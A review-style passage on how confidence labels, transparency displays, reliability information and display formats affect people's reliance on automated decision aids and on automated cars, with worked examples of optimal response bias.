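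In the icing experiment, by contrast, low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do better by rejecting all of it if they then chose the right alternative often enough. With two alternatives, they would have to choose correctly in more than a third of the cases where the advice was wrong.

The experimenters cite this difference in reliability as a reason their results differ from those from the pilots. But the experiments differed in many other ways, including participants, time pressure and type of display, so the arithmetic cannot show that reliability alone was responsible.

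The better choice would switch from accepting to rejecting the recommendations marked "somewhat" if sending the wrong vehicle on the aid's advice did twice as much harm as rejecting a correct recommendation. Accepting all 50 would then do 40 units of harm, and rejecting them would do 30.

### Using the label to decide what to check

An operator can still use a label to decide which recommendations to check. During practice missions without the aid, participants chose the right vehicle about 83% of the time. They were therefore more accurate than the aid when it was somewhat confident, but less accurate when it was highly confident. The table shows the results of some simple rules, assuming participants' accuracy stays at 83%.

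| Rule | Right decisions per 100 missions | Missions to work out without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Reject everything marked "somewhat" | 65 | 0 |
| Accept everything | 75 | 0 |
| Ignore the aid | 83 | 100 |
| Accept "highly" and work out "somewhat" | 86 or 87 | 50 |

The last rule gives the best results and requires participants to work out only half of the missions themselves. But participants did not seem to save much effort this way. They took about 14 seconds to reach a correct decision without the aid, and still took more than 10 seconds with it when its advice was marked "highly" confident. That was less than two seconds faster than when the advice was marked "somewhat" confident. They probably kept examining most of the advice marked "highly", though this cannot be confirmed without eye tracking.

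They had little reason to stop, because the experimenters paid a bonus for good performance, the time limit was generous and they had no other task.

### How much the labels could have helped

Participants did not have to choose between following the aid and ignoring it. They could accept doubtful advice when their own assessment narrowly disagreed with it and reject it when they were sure it was wrong. The model behind d' and c gives the bias that produces the most right decisions:

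best c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d'

Here p is the probability that the advice is right, and ln is the natural logarithm. The more reliable the advice, the further an operator should lean towards accepting it. The next table uses a d' of about 1.9, the value for a person who is right 83% of the time without the aid and favours neither vehicle.

| Advice | Chance that it is right | Best c | Participants' c |
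|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 75% | −0.58 | −0.31 |
| "Somewhat" | 60% | −0.21 | −0.23 |
| "Highly" | 90% | −1.16 | −0.53 |

Participants handled advice marked "somewhat" about as well as they could. The "highly" label made them more willing to accept advice, but they were still too reluctant. They accepted 91% of the correct recommendations with this label, but should have accepted about 98% to get the most missions right.

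The same policy would catch only about 42% of the errors marked "highly", compared with the 64% that participants caught. An operator can thus improve the overall score by letting more of the aid's rare confident errors through. This may be acceptable when a mistake wastes a little fuel, but not when it could kill people.

On these assumptions, using the labels perfectly would raise right decisions from about 86 to 88 per 100, and overall d' by about 0.2. The 95% margin of error for the difference in d' between the two groups was about 0.3, so the experiment could have missed the benefit even if participants had used the labels perfectly. The experiment is good evidence that these labels did not greatly improve decisions, but weak evidence that they had no benefit.

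### Displaying the aid's reasoning

The experimenters also tested transparency in the same experiment and found a clear improvement. Every participant completed 100 missions with low transparency and 100 with high. The low version showed how the aid had weighted arrival time, discoverability and fuel. The high version also showed which vehicle the aid rated better on each of these and how it had calculated the scores, including which environmental factors it had used. If the aid had failed to include some rain, the rain symbol would be missing from its calculation.

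| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | .86 | .91 |
| Correct rejection rate | .72 | .73 |
| d' | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| c | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Time (seconds) | 11.7 | 10.7 |
| Workload | 4.5 | 4.2 |

(One summary in the paper gives the two hit rates the other way round, which conflicts with its detailed results.)

High transparency significantly improved every measure in the table except the correct rejection rate, if a stronger tendency to agree counts as an improvement. It led to about four more correct decisions per 100 missions, nearly all because participants accepted more correct advice. They caught almost the same number of errors with either display. Transparency therefore reduced disuse but not misuse, although the display contained the evidence needed to find the errors.

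One possible reason is that confirming advice is easier than finding a fault in it. A participant who already favoured the boat could quickly see that the aid gave it the better scores, but had to compare the aid's calculation with the map to notice a missing symbol. Even then, an error in the calculation did not prove that the recommendation was wrong, because on 10% of the missions where the aid chose the right vehicle, it had made an error too small to matter.

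Participants in this experiment were too reluctant to agree with the aid to begin with, so their shift towards agreement was in the right direction, and they did not accept more incorrect advice. The experimenters still warn that transparency may make people rely too much on incorrect advice. That warning has more support from a study they cite by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in which more transparency lowered the correct rejection rate.

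The experimenters had also expected a low-confidence label to prompt participants to examine the aid's reasoning, and the more transparent display to help them find the error. But when the aid was somewhat confident, participants rejected 74% of its errors with low transparency and 75% with high transparency. They spent more time on these missions, but there is no sign that they used the extra time to find more errors in the aid's calculations.

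### How dependable the benefit of transparency is

In two later experiments with the same task, greater transparency did not significantly improve d' overall. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* reports both, along with a combined analysis of six experiments by the same research group. Averaged over all six, greater transparency raised the hit rate and d', made decisions faster and lowered workload, but did not significantly raise the correct rejection rate. The pattern is fairly consistent, but it may not hold for other tasks.

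The later experiments also let participants choose when to see the more detailed display. They asked for it on only 39% of missions in one experiment and 43% in the other, although it was free and appeared immediately. In the first experiment, they tended to choose it for missions they considered difficult, but they chose it about as often whether a mistake would cost them more or less of their bonus. Having this choice did not make their decisions more accurate. These experiments had no confidence labels, so participants had to judge for themselves when to check the aid.

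In another experiment, reported in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) asked 142 students to choose vehicles with or without a system's recommendation, and showed some of them the system's calculations. Students who saw the calculations chose the right vehicle more often than those who did not when they had a recommendation, but there was no significant difference when they had none. This suggests that the calculations helped people evaluate advice more than they helped people choose for themselves. The evidence is tentative, however, because the benefit did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

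In that experiment, students who saw calculations took about 18 seconds to reach a correct decision, compared with 14 seconds for those who did not. Students took about 16 seconds with the more detailed version and about 20 with the less detailed one. So more transparency does not always save time. The students who saw calculations also had to report whether the calculations were accurate, which may have made them read more closely.

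### Telling people how reliable the aid is

A label on each recommendation is one way to tell people how far to rely on an aid. Another is to describe its reliability in general terms before they begin, as *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) did with 193 participants. Each participant's aid was either 90% or 65% reliable throughout. The instructions described the better aid as "highly reliable" but not perfect and the worse one as "only reasonably reliable", without giving the percentages.

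The researchers counted the aid as reliable on a mission only if its calculations were accurate and its recommendation was correct. To score a hit, participants had to accept correct advice about which vehicle to choose and also judge correctly whether the information behind it was accurate.

With a moderately transparent display, participants had a lower hit rate when they used the worse aid than when they used the better one. With a more transparent display, the hit rate did not differ significantly between the two aids. Participants using this display could see when the worse aid was right and did not have to rely on its general reputation.

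Even with the more transparent display, participants rejected fewer of the better aid's wrong recommendations (65%) than of the worse aid's (76%). These rates were similar to the 64% and 74% for advice marked "highly" and "somewhat" in the later experiment. In both cases, people were less likely to catch an error when they had good reason to expect the aid to be right. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that participants examined the better aid's reasoning less closely, but did not measure where participants looked. The evidence for the lower rejection rate is also limited, because the effect of reliability on error detection did not differ significantly between the two displays.

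Participants with the better aid read a more favourable description of it, but they also saw it make fewer errors and received feedback after every mission. The experiment therefore does not isolate the effect of the description. Doing so would require a group that used the same aid without being told how reliable it was.

### Confidence figures for a ship's collision adviser

*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) found no benefit from confidence figures in a different task. In the study, 56 students steered a simulated ship to avoid another ship. An aid recommended a turn in 32 of the 40 scenarios, and 24 of these recommendations were correct. It also showed half of the students its confidence as a percentage. The error counts below are calculated from the reported error rates.

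| Displayed confidence | Recommended turns | Wrong | Actual share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65–69% | 12 | 5 | 58% |
| 70–74% | 11 | 3 | 73% |
| 75–80% | 9 | 0 | 100% |

Students who saw the confidence figures followed 76% of the correct recommendations, and those who didn't followed 75%. For wrong recommendations, the rates were 61% and 51%. Neither difference was significant, and the figures had no significant effect on the distance between the ships or on trust.

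As with the vehicles, even the least confident advice was more likely right than wrong. A student who went the other way on all 12 of those turns would have been right 22 times, compared with 24 for a student who accepted all the advice. The displayed confidence values also understated how much accuracy varied. They spanned only 15 points, while accuracy ranged from 58% to 100%, so a student who took them at face value would have had little reason to treat the recommendations differently.

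Students may also have already been able to see what the figures showed. The aid's confidence depended on how difficult the scenario was, unlike the labels on the vehicle missions. Across both groups, students followed about 81% of recommendations in the easiest scenarios and 64% in the hardest. Some of that difference arose because the aid made more errors in hard scenarios, but students also followed correct advice less often there. Pharmer and colleagues think students learned from feedback that the aid was less reliable in hard scenarios.

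The study was small, with only eight wrong recommendations per student. Its Bayesian analysis of how often students followed wrong advice favoured no effect over an effect by only about two to one, evidence too weak to rule out a modest benefit or harm.

Their first experiment, with 72 students, tested the effect of information given before the task. The students knew a rule of navigation that usually favours turning right to pass behind the other ship, so they tended to distrust advice to turn left. The researchers told them that the aid took such rules into account. The students then followed 61% of correct advice to turn left, compared with 48% in an earlier experiment with an aid that did not consider the rules. They also followed 68% of the aid's wrong advice, compared with 85% in the earlier experiment. These improvements may not be due to the instructions alone, because the aid's method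 had also changed and the comparison was between separate experiments.

### When labels might help more

Participants in the vehicle experiment had enough time to examine every recommendation, but real operators may have to supervise several vehicles and answer messages at the same time. The labels help much more when time is short. Suppose an operator has time to work out only 50 of 100 missions and accepts the aid's advice on the rest. Without labels, an operator who chooses the 50 at random will get about 79 decisions right. Working out the 50 missions marked "somewhat" instead raises the total to 86 or 87.

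The experimenters suggest this could be why graded alarms have helped people who had a second task, while their own confidence labels did not help people who had only one. They recommend testing the labels on the vehicle task when participants also have other work to do. The calculation supports their suggestion, but busy participants might also ignore the labels, or accept doubtful advice because they have no time to check it.

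Another limitation is that the aid gave equal numbers of "highly" and "somewhat" labels. If only ten recommendations in 100 were marked "somewhat", an operator could check all of them with little effort. At the same reliabilities, accepting every recommendation would give 87 right decisions, and working out those ten missions by hand would give about 89. The gain is small because few cases are doubtful. But working out ten missions at random would slightly reduce the number of right decisions, because the operator would often be replacing advice that is right 90% of the time with their own less accurate judgement. A rare warning might also attract more attention than one that appears on half the missions, and the experimenters propose to test this.

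The participants were also students with about 20 minutes of instruction and 20 practice missions. Experienced operators would probably be more accurate without the aid, and so gain more from checking its low-confidence advice. They might also know what usually lowers the aid's confidence, such as an old weather report, and check that first. In the experiment, labels were assigned at random, so there was no such cause to find. This isolated the effect of the label, but it means the experiment shows little about what an expert could do with it.

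## Pictures, numbers and words for the same confidence

The vehicle aid showed its confidence in words, and the ship's collision adviser used a percentage. Neither display clearly improved decisions, but designers can show the same confidence in many other ways. Experiments on these formats have had mixed results. In a simulated combat task, the form and position of the display changed how people used an aid, but in a colour-judgement task no format helped.

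### Seven ways to show 70%

Suppose an aid identifies an approaching aircraft as friendly and is 70% confident. The table shows seven ways to display this.

| Format | Example | Easy to read | Hidden or hard to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | "70%" | The exact value | How the aircraft compares with others, unless the operator reads every number |
| Likelihood ratio | "2.3 to 1 for friendly" | How strongly the evidence favours "friendly" | How common friendly aircraft are |
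| Word | "Probably friendly" | The likelier answer | Whether the value is nearer 60% or 80% |
| Bar | A bar filled to 70% of its length | Which of several aircraft has the highest value | The exact value |
| Pie chart | A circle that is 70% blue and 30% red | Both possibilities and their shares | Small differences, such as 70% against 73% |
| Blurred icon | A slightly blurred "friendly" symbol | That there is some doubt about this aircraft | The value, and sometimes the symbol itself |
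| Trend line | A line that has fallen from 90% to 70% | Whether confidence is rising or falling | Why it changed |

The likelihood ratio is the easiest format to misread. It is how many times more likely the aid's evidence would be if the aircraft were friendly than if it were hostile. When half of all aircraft are friendly, a ratio of 2.3 to 1 means a 70% chance that a given aircraft is friendly. When only one in ten is friendly, the same ratio means a chance of about 20%, so an operator who reads "2.3 to 1" as the odds that the aircraft is friendly will be badly wrong. A percentage that already accounts for how common friendly aircraft are avoids this error, but it becomes out of date if the mix of aircraft changes.

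A number is the easiest format to compare with a threshold for accepting advice. In *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, a position paper from the US Army Research Laboratory, Marusich, Files and colleagues write that numbers are more precise than words. But they point out that people find it hard to take in many numbers at once and see how they relate, so a picture may suit an operator who is watching several things. They also cite evidence that people decide somewhat differently when the same data is shown as numbers rather than pictures, although few experiments have compared the two directly. Both experts and novices misread pictures of uncertainty, and Marusich and colleagues doubt that any one picture is best for every task and person.

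### Why people read the same word differently

A more basic problem with words is that people attach different numbers to them. According to Marusich and colleagues, a review of research found that the meaning of expressions such as "possibly" and "probably" varied between people and between contexts.

Suppose that wrongly treating an aircraft as friendly is three times as harmful as wrongly treating it as hostile, so operators should accept the aid's "friendly" only if it is at least 75% likely to be correct. The aid is 70% confident and displays "probably friendly". One operator takes "probably" to mean 60% and rejects the advice, while another takes it to mean 85% and accepts it. Both believe the aid completely and agree on how harmful each error is, so a questionnaire about trust would not reveal why they act differently.

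Organisations can publish a list that gives each confidence word a range of numbers. Marusich and colleagues note that such a list makes communication precise only if the receivers understand the words as the senders do. Operators therefore need training in what the words mean, and trainers can check their understanding by asking them to give a number for each word.

Even then, operators may not act on the number. Participants in the vehicle experiment had learned that "highly" confident meant 90%, but they accepted this advice about as readily as they should have if it were right only 73% of the time. The experiment had no group that saw percentages instead of words, so it could not show whether the wording contributed.

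Warnings that give no probability can also change decisions. In an experiment described in *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whether the soldiers they met were hostile. When the instructions for a block of encounters warned of a general threat, the reservists reported more hostile soldiers. They did not correctly identify significantly more of the real enemies, and they were marginally more likely to mistake friendly or neutral soldiers for enemies.

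### What "unknown" means to a soldier

The same Canadian research project studied an aid whose answer is ambiguous even when the device works as designed. An interrogator on a soldier's rifle sends a laser query to a target. If a transponder on the target's helmet replies, the aid identifies the target as friendly. If not, the aid answers "unknown", and the target could be an enemy, a civilian or a friendly soldier whose transponder has failed.

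How often "unknown" means "enemy" depends on who is in the area. Suppose a soldier encounters 60 friendly soldiers and 28 enemies, and one in five of the friendly soldiers' transponders has failed. The aid labels all 28 enemies and 12 of the friendly soldiers "unknown", so 70% of the people with that label are enemies. If there were only three enemies, the share would fall to 20%, even though the device worked as well as before. Soldiers cannot work out the share from the word "unknown", and people can die if a soldier mistakes a friend for an enemy or an enemy for a friend.

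In *Trust and reliance on an automated combat identification system*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested whether it helps to tell people how reliable an automated aid's answers are. Twenty-four participants decided whether to shoot at targets in a simulation, with and without the aid. The aid's reliability varied, and half of the participants were told what it was.

The researchers measured reliance by comparing each participant's response bias with the best possible bias. In this task a hit means shooting an enemy, a false alarm means shooting a friend, and a negative c means leaning towards shooting. Let p be the chance that an "unknown" target is an enemy, W the cost of shooting a friend and G the cost of sparing an enemy. With these costs added, the earlier formula for the best bias becomes

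best c = ln[(1 − p) × W / (p × G)] / d'

Suppose p is 70% and a participant can tell friends from enemies by sight with a d' of 1.5. If both mistakes are equally bad, the best c is −0.56. A participant with a c of −0.1 relies too little on the aid's answer, and one with a c of −1.2 relies on it too much. If shooting a friend is three times as bad as failing to shoot an enemy, the best c is +0.17, so even at 70% the participant should lean slightly against shooting. Comparing a participant's c with the best c is better than counting how often they follow the aid, because it shows whether they follow it as much as they should.

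Participants had trouble estimating the aid's reliability on their own. Those who were told it adjusted their bias more appropriately, and Bryant concludes that disclosing the true reliability led to appropriate trust and reliance. This result is more favourable to overall reliability figures than the icing experiment's, but here they were compared with no figure rather than with continual updates.

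Participants in the experiment who believed the aid was more reliable tended to trust it more, and those who trusted it more tended to rely on it more. But belief and reliance were not strongly correlated. Bryant takes this to suggest that belief affects reliance through trust, which is plausible, but the study was too small to establish it. If belief and trust correlated at 0.6, trust and reliance also correlated at 0.6, and belief affected reliance only through trust, then belief and reliance would correlate at only 0.36. That is below the correlation of about 0.40 needed for statistical significance with 24 people.

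A second experiment in the project tested whether differences between the simulated aid and real prototypes mattered, by varying how participants activated the aid and the form its answer took. These changes affected participants' trust but generally not their reliance. Designers who asked only which version people trusted could therefore have chosen a format that made little difference to participants' decisions to shoot.

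### A pie chart or a fading mesh

Telling people an aid's reliability in advance works only while that reliability stays the same, so the next step was to show it on the display. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2009), in *Human reliance on an automated combat identification system*, compared a pie chart of the reliability with a mesh that broke up and dimmed as the reliability fell. Each appeared either with the aid's identification of the target or separately from it.

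The results differed by measure. According to Bryant, the mesh increased participants' sensitivity, their ability to tell enemies from friends. Showing the reliability together with the identification led to more appropriate reliance on the aid. The format therefore affected people's decisions as well as their preferences.

Showing the aid's answer and its reliability together helps because a participant with a separate display has to look away from the target, read the reliability and connect it with an answer shown elsewhere. If the target is in view for two seconds and the extra look lasts half a second, that look takes a quarter of the available time. With several targets on the screen, the participant could also apply the reliability to the wrong one.

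The reason the mesh improved sensitivity is less clear, since a pie chart shows the proportion more exactly. Perhaps participants could notice a faded mesh while still looking at the target, and so had more time to examine the uniform and weapon. If so, the advantage should shrink when people have plenty of time or when the mesh covers the details they need to see.

Earlier work on radar displays had similar results. In *Utilizing graphical formats to convey uncertainty in a decision-making task* (Finger and Bisantz, 2002), people could rank degraded (blurred) icons by how uncertain they looked. Participants in a second study decided whether radar contacts were hostile or friendly. Those who saw only degraded icons did at least as well as those who also saw numerical probabilities, and better on some measures. So people can act on a degraded icon without an exact figure, at least when they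 mainly need to know which answer is more likely and roughly by how much.

### No benefit from graded certainty in a colour task

A series of experiments at Flinders University in Australia gives the strongest reason to doubt that format matters much. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) had participants judge whether images made of dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, working either alone or with an aid that was right 93% of the time. They compared the participants' performance with the predictions of seven statistical models of how two judges might combine their opinions, some efficient and some inefficient.

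The aid helped, but much less than it could have. The thesis *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* reports that across three experiments, participants' performance was closest to some of the least efficient models. Participants did about as well with an aid that only named a colour as with one that also gave a graded judgement.

The graded judgement in those experiments was a numerical rating of how strong the evidence was. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence in an Aided Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley then tried other formats to help people combine the aid's judgement with their own. These included a likelihood ratio, such as 39 to 1, and a percentage. If the two colours are equally common, 39 to 1 is the same as 97.5%. Neither format improved use of the aid. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Endsley and Kiris (1994) also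 found no benefit from graded certainty when they studied how to present the advice of expert systems in fighter aircraft.

An invented example helps explain why. Suppose a participant working alone is right about 77% of the time and makes errors unrelated to those of the 93% reliable aid. The table compares ways of using the aid, assuming the two colours are equally common.

| Strategy | Share of images judged correctly |
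|---|---|
| Ignore the aid | 77% |
| Toss a coin whenever the aid disagrees | 85% |
| Always follow the aid | 93% |
| Overrule the aid only on very strong contrary evidence | 93.5% |
| Combine own evidence perfectly with the aid's graded certainty | 95% |

Graded certainty adds at most about 1.5 percentage points for someone who already uses the aid perfectly. Someone who settles disagreements with the aid by tossing a coin loses eight points compared with always following it. The participants' main problem was probably that they gave their own judgement too much weight, and changing how the aid shows its certainty does little to correct that. Telling them how often their own judgements were right might have helped more, since feedback improved people's use of a better aid in Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment.

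Later experiments fit this explanation. In *Leaving money on the table*, 127 participants did a similar task at different levels of difficulty and with aids of different reliability. Their performance fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and the task was hardest. Giving one's own judgement too much weight reduces accuracy most under these conditions. If the participant in the table were right only 60% of the time alone on a harder task, tossing a coin to settle disagreements with the aid would give 76.5% accuracy, more than 16 points lower than following the aid.

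Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, tested aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable. Only the 85% and 96% aids improved discrimination. Even perfect use of the 60% aid would raise a person who is right 77% of the time to only about 78.5%, so the lack of improvement with that aid does not show that people used it badly.

### Number of levels

The format also determines how many levels of confidence an operator can tell apart. A numeric display can distinguish 70% from 73%, while a display with only three words gives both the same label. But the extra levels help only when they change the operator's decision.

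Suppose an aid gives 500 pieces of advice, 100 each at confidences of 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95%, and that these confidences are accurate. Accepting wrong advice adds a loss of 4 and rejecting right advice adds a loss of 1, so the operator should accept advice that has more than an 80% chance of being right. The table shows the lowest total loss an operator can achieve with each display.

| Display | Lowest total loss |
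|---|---|
| No confidence information | 375 |
| Two levels, divided at 70% | 300 |
| Three levels, divided at 60% and 90% | 300 |
| Two levels, divided at 80% | 275 |
| All five values | 275 |

Two levels are as good as five if the boundary between them matches the operator's threshold, and three badly placed levels are no better than two. If an aid must use words, its designers should therefore first work out the confidence at which operators ought to change their decision, and have the wording change there. This is difficult when the consequences of an error vary between situations or when operators have evidence of their own, because the threshold then changes from case to case. Finer levels are safer in those situations.

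Bisantz, Marsiglio and Munch (2005), in *Displaying Uncertainty*, tested display format and the number of probability levels in a simulated stock-buying task. Participants saw the chance that a stock would be profitable as blurred and coloured icons, phrases, numbers or combinations of these. The format made little difference to performance, but participants did better when the display divided the probabilities into finer steps. In a further experiment, participants judged which probabilities the displays represented, and their answers were similar across formats and between people.

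That last result appears to conflict with the evidence that people interpret the same words differently. Context may explain some of the conflict, because people can judge "likely" by its place in the order when they see it in a set of phrases, but not when they read it alone in a message. An operator who sees only one warning in a shift is closer to reading the word alone.

The number of confidence levels does not explain the results of the colour task, because percentages and likelihood ratios can show very fine differences and still did not help. Fine levels are useful only to people who already give the aid enough weight.

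### Placement and time

Differences between the combat and colour tasks could explain much of the disagreement in their results. In the colour task, someone who knows that the aid is right 93% of the time can act on the answer "blue". In the combat task, a soldier can do little with the answer "unknown" without some idea of how often an "unknown" turns out to be an enemy. Reliability information could therefore help more in the combat task.

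Placement could matter more in combat for a similar reason. People who judge one image of dots at a time cannot connect the aid's cue with the wrong image. A soldier may have several people in view, some of them moving or partly hidden. The icing experiment used only one format, so it does not show whether pilots would have done better with confidence displayed next to the diagnosis. (Researchers have tried some of these placements with drivers.)

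Time pressure could favour either an icon or a number. A busy operator may get more from a faded icon than from a number that takes longer to read. But the operator may also decide too hastily from the icon, when a number would have shown that the case was close to the threshold. To separate these effects, experimenters would need to give everyone the same aid and task, and vary the display's format, its position and the time available independently.

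Such an experiment also needs a definite standard of good performance. Jessica (2024), in *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making*, a post on a statistics blog, argues that many experiments that rank displays are not very informative because they define the decision task too loosely. If participants do not know how serious each mistake is, one may reject advice at 70% and another accept it without either being wrong. The combat and colour experiments are stronger than many in this respect, because the researchers compared participants with the best possible use of the aid. When formats are compared only with each other, people can still use the best-scoring one badly.

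### Practice with an unfamiliar display

Participants may also do badly with a format because it is new to them. Marusich and colleagues describe an experiment in which people used displays of uncertainty about when a bus would arrive, made a choice and received feedback. They did better as the experiment went on. In another experiment, people combined several uncertain estimates of a location and improved with practice and feedback, even on displays they had not practised with.

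These gains could come from reading the displays better or from learning a better strategy for the task. A follow-up tested people who had practised combining locations on a related task with a very different display. They were much faster than people who had not practised, but no more accurate. The time saved is still useful to an operator who has other work to do.

Marusich and colleagues recommend that experimenters include repeated practice with feedback, so they do not mistake inexperience for an inability to reason about uncertainty. Operators in service may use the same display for years, and the format that looks best after 20 minutes may not be best after a month. However, people in the vehicle and ship experiments still followed many wrong recommendations despite practice with feedback.

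## Uncertainty displays in automated cars

Most of the displays described so far accompanied advice that a person could accept or reject. An automated car, like the engine monitor, acts without waiting for approval. Its driver can correct a mistake only by taking control, sometimes within seconds, and may be reading or working when that becomes necessary.

Several of the experiments below simulated conditional automation, which is level 3 on the scale set by the engineering association SAE International. The car drives itself in some conditions, and the driver can do other things but has to take over when the car issues a takeover request, such as a sound and a flashing light. At 70 mph, a request seven seconds before a collision leaves about 220 metres. If the driver takes two seconds to react, the car travels more than 60 metres in that time.

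Misuse here means ignoring the road when the car is likely to fail, and disuse means watching the road or taking over when the car could drive without help. Experimenters measure how quickly drivers take control and how large a safety margin they keep, because the car gives no advice for drivers to accept or reject. The usual margin is the time to collision, which is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it. A car travelling at 30 metres per second towards a stopped vehicle 60 metres away has a time to collision of two seconds.

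### An uncertain face and seven bars

Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver-Automation Interaction*, tested an uncertainty symbol in a driving simulator. When the situation was unclear, a schematic face with a confused look and open palms appeared on the instrument panel. Kunze (2019), in *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving*, a doctoral thesis on such displays, reports that drivers who had the symbol kept a longer time to collision than a control group and looked at the road more before critical situations. Krüger, Driessen and colleagues (2020), in *Feeling Uncertain*, a review of this research, add that these drivers also understood the system better and accepted it more readily.

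Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) instead used a continuous display of seven bars on the instrument panel, like the signal bars on a phone, to show how able the car was to drive itself in simulated snow. According to Kunze, drivers with the bars spent longer on other tasks and looked away from the road more than a control group, but took control faster.

The drivers who watched the road less were better prepared, possibly because the display helped them choose when to look. The invented example below shows how this could happen, assuming that conditions are poor a quarter of the time.

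| | No display | Bars |
|---|---|---|
| Time watching the road in poor conditions | 40% | 80% |
| Time watching the road in good conditions | 40% | 20% |
| Time watching the road overall | 40% | 35% |
| Chance of watching when the car fails, if 90% of failures occur in poor conditions | 40% | 74% |
| Chance of watching when the car fails, if failures are equally likely at any time | 40% | 35% |

The last row shows the risk of relying on the bars. A driver who does so is less likely to be watching when the car fails in conditions that the display marks as good. An experiment in which the car fails only when the display shows high uncertainty cannot detect this harm.

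*Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) reports that the face raised drivers' trust in the automation and the bars lowered it. Perhaps the absence of the face reassured drivers in ordinary situations, while the bars kept reminding them how snow affected the car's abilities. If so, both changes in trust could have been appropriate, but an average trust rating cannot show whether they were.

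### Drivers busy with another task

Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019), in *Automation Transparency*, measured trust repeatedly as conditions changed, along with gaze and workload, which earlier experiments had largely left out. While a simulated car drove itself along a motorway at 70 mph for 20 minutes, the 34 volunteers inside searched for targets among distractors on a tablet fixed to the centre console. Fog varied the visibility from more than 1,000 metres to about 90.

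One group also had an animated heartbeat on the instrument panel, with a number beside it. The rate rose from 50 beats per minute in clear air to 140 in thick fog, and the screen turned red for half a second at each increase. The automation failed only once, in thick fog. Both groups then received a takeover request seven seconds before the car would have hit a stopped vehicle.

| | No display | Heartbeat display |
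|---|---|---|
| Smallest time to collision | 1.6 seconds | 2.8 seconds |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 2.5 m/s² | 1.6 m/s² |
| Time until the driver first steered or used a pedal | 2.4 seconds | 2.1 seconds |

Drivers with the display steered more gently and kept an extra margin of about 1.1 seconds, which is 35 metres at 70 mph. Both differences (the first two rows) were significant, but the 95% margin of error on the extra time is about one second, so the true benefit could be very small or twice as large. The difference in reaction time was not significant, so drivers with the display did not clearly respond sooner.

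Only drivers with the display trusted the car less in thicker fog. In the 40 seconds before the takeover request, when the fog was thickest, they spent 22 percentage points more of their time looking at the road than in the preceding 40 seconds of clear air. They took nearly all of this time from the search task. The control group did not significantly change how it divided its attention. Drivers with the display also gave more correct answers when the experimenters froze the simulation and asked about the surrounding traffic.

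Both groups could see the fog by looking up. Drivers without the display may have been too absorbed in the tablet to notice it, or may not have connected it with the car's reliability. No group learned beforehand that fog impairs the sensors but drove without the heartbeat display, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the display and how much from knowing that fog makes the car unreliable.

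The display also had drawbacks. Drivers with the display solved fewer search problems, even when the air was clear and uncertainty was lowest. They also reported significantly greater effort, although the other workload ratings did not differ significantly.

### Why distracted drivers miss a dashboard display

Drivers absorbed in something else may rarely look at the instrument panel and so miss brief changes. If the car's uncertainty rises ten seconds before the automation fails, a driver has to check about every ten seconds to be sure of seeing it in time. If each check takes a second, checking uses 10% of the driver's time.

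The drivers in the heartbeat experiment faced a similar trade-off. They spent about 12% of their time before the takeover request looking at the display, and they particularly disliked having to keep checking it. Looking at the display takes drivers' eyes off the road, so it can distract them from the hazard it is supposed to help them notice.

Kunze and colleagues doubt that people would keep up this effort in a car that usually drives safely. They cite a simulator study by Large, Burnett and colleagues (2017) in which drivers missed changes on a visual display after watching it for a long time.

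### A light strip and a vibrating seat

In his thesis, Kunze developed a display that drivers could notice without looking directly at it. A light strip on top of the centre console changed in colour and length as uncertainty rose. At the highest level, the strip also moved and motors in the seat vibrated. Twenty-four drivers tried both this display and the heartbeat display, in separate 20-minute drives with the same kind of search task. Half used each display first. Each drive ended with a takeover request seven seconds before a collision with a stopped vehicle.

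| | Heartbeat display | Light strip and seat |
|---|---|---|
| Time looking at the display at the highest uncertainty | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Time looking at the road at the highest uncertainty | 31.8% | 45.1% |
| Smallest time to collision | 2.5 seconds | 3.5 seconds |
| Time until the driver first steered or used a pedal | 2.0 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| Average rating of mental demand | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| Average rating of effort | 5.2 | 3.1 |

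All these differences were significant except the one in reaction time. Twenty drivers preferred the light strip and seat, three preferred the heartbeat and one was undecided. One driver said a growing light would be hard to miss, whereas a number on the panel might change unnoticed and so needed frequent checks.

Trust fell by about 19 percentage points for each step up in uncertainty. The new display seems to have helped because drivers noticed a change sooner and did not have to keep looking away to check for one. It probably did not help by calibrating trust better, since trust did not differ significantly between the displays.

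The comparison is limited, however, because the experiment tested the light and the vibration only together and included no drive without an uncertainty display. The car failed at the highest level of uncertainty, after the seat had already vibrated, so the vibration may have worked largely as an early alarm. A plain seat warning without the graded light might have produced the same safety margin.

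Drivers looked at the light strip most when uncertainty was low to moderate, which was when it first lit up. Kunze suggests that the light briefly distracted them and might do so less as they got used to it. He adds that the strip needs testing on real roads, where different lighting could make it harder to see.

### Showing what the car is uncertain about

A heartbeat display or a light strip shows how uncertain the car is but not why, so a driver who looks up from a tablet still has to find the problem. It could be a vehicle ahead, a vehicle in the next lane or a missing road marking.

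Krüger and colleagues used a belt of 16 small motors to warn drivers of vehicles on a collision course. A vibration at the driver's front or back indicated the vehicle's direction. It began when the time to collision dropped below nine seconds and strengthened linearly as that time fell, so that with three seconds left it was about two-thirds of the way to full strength. When the sensors could not tell which lane the vehicle was in, the vibration swept back and forth between the possible directions.

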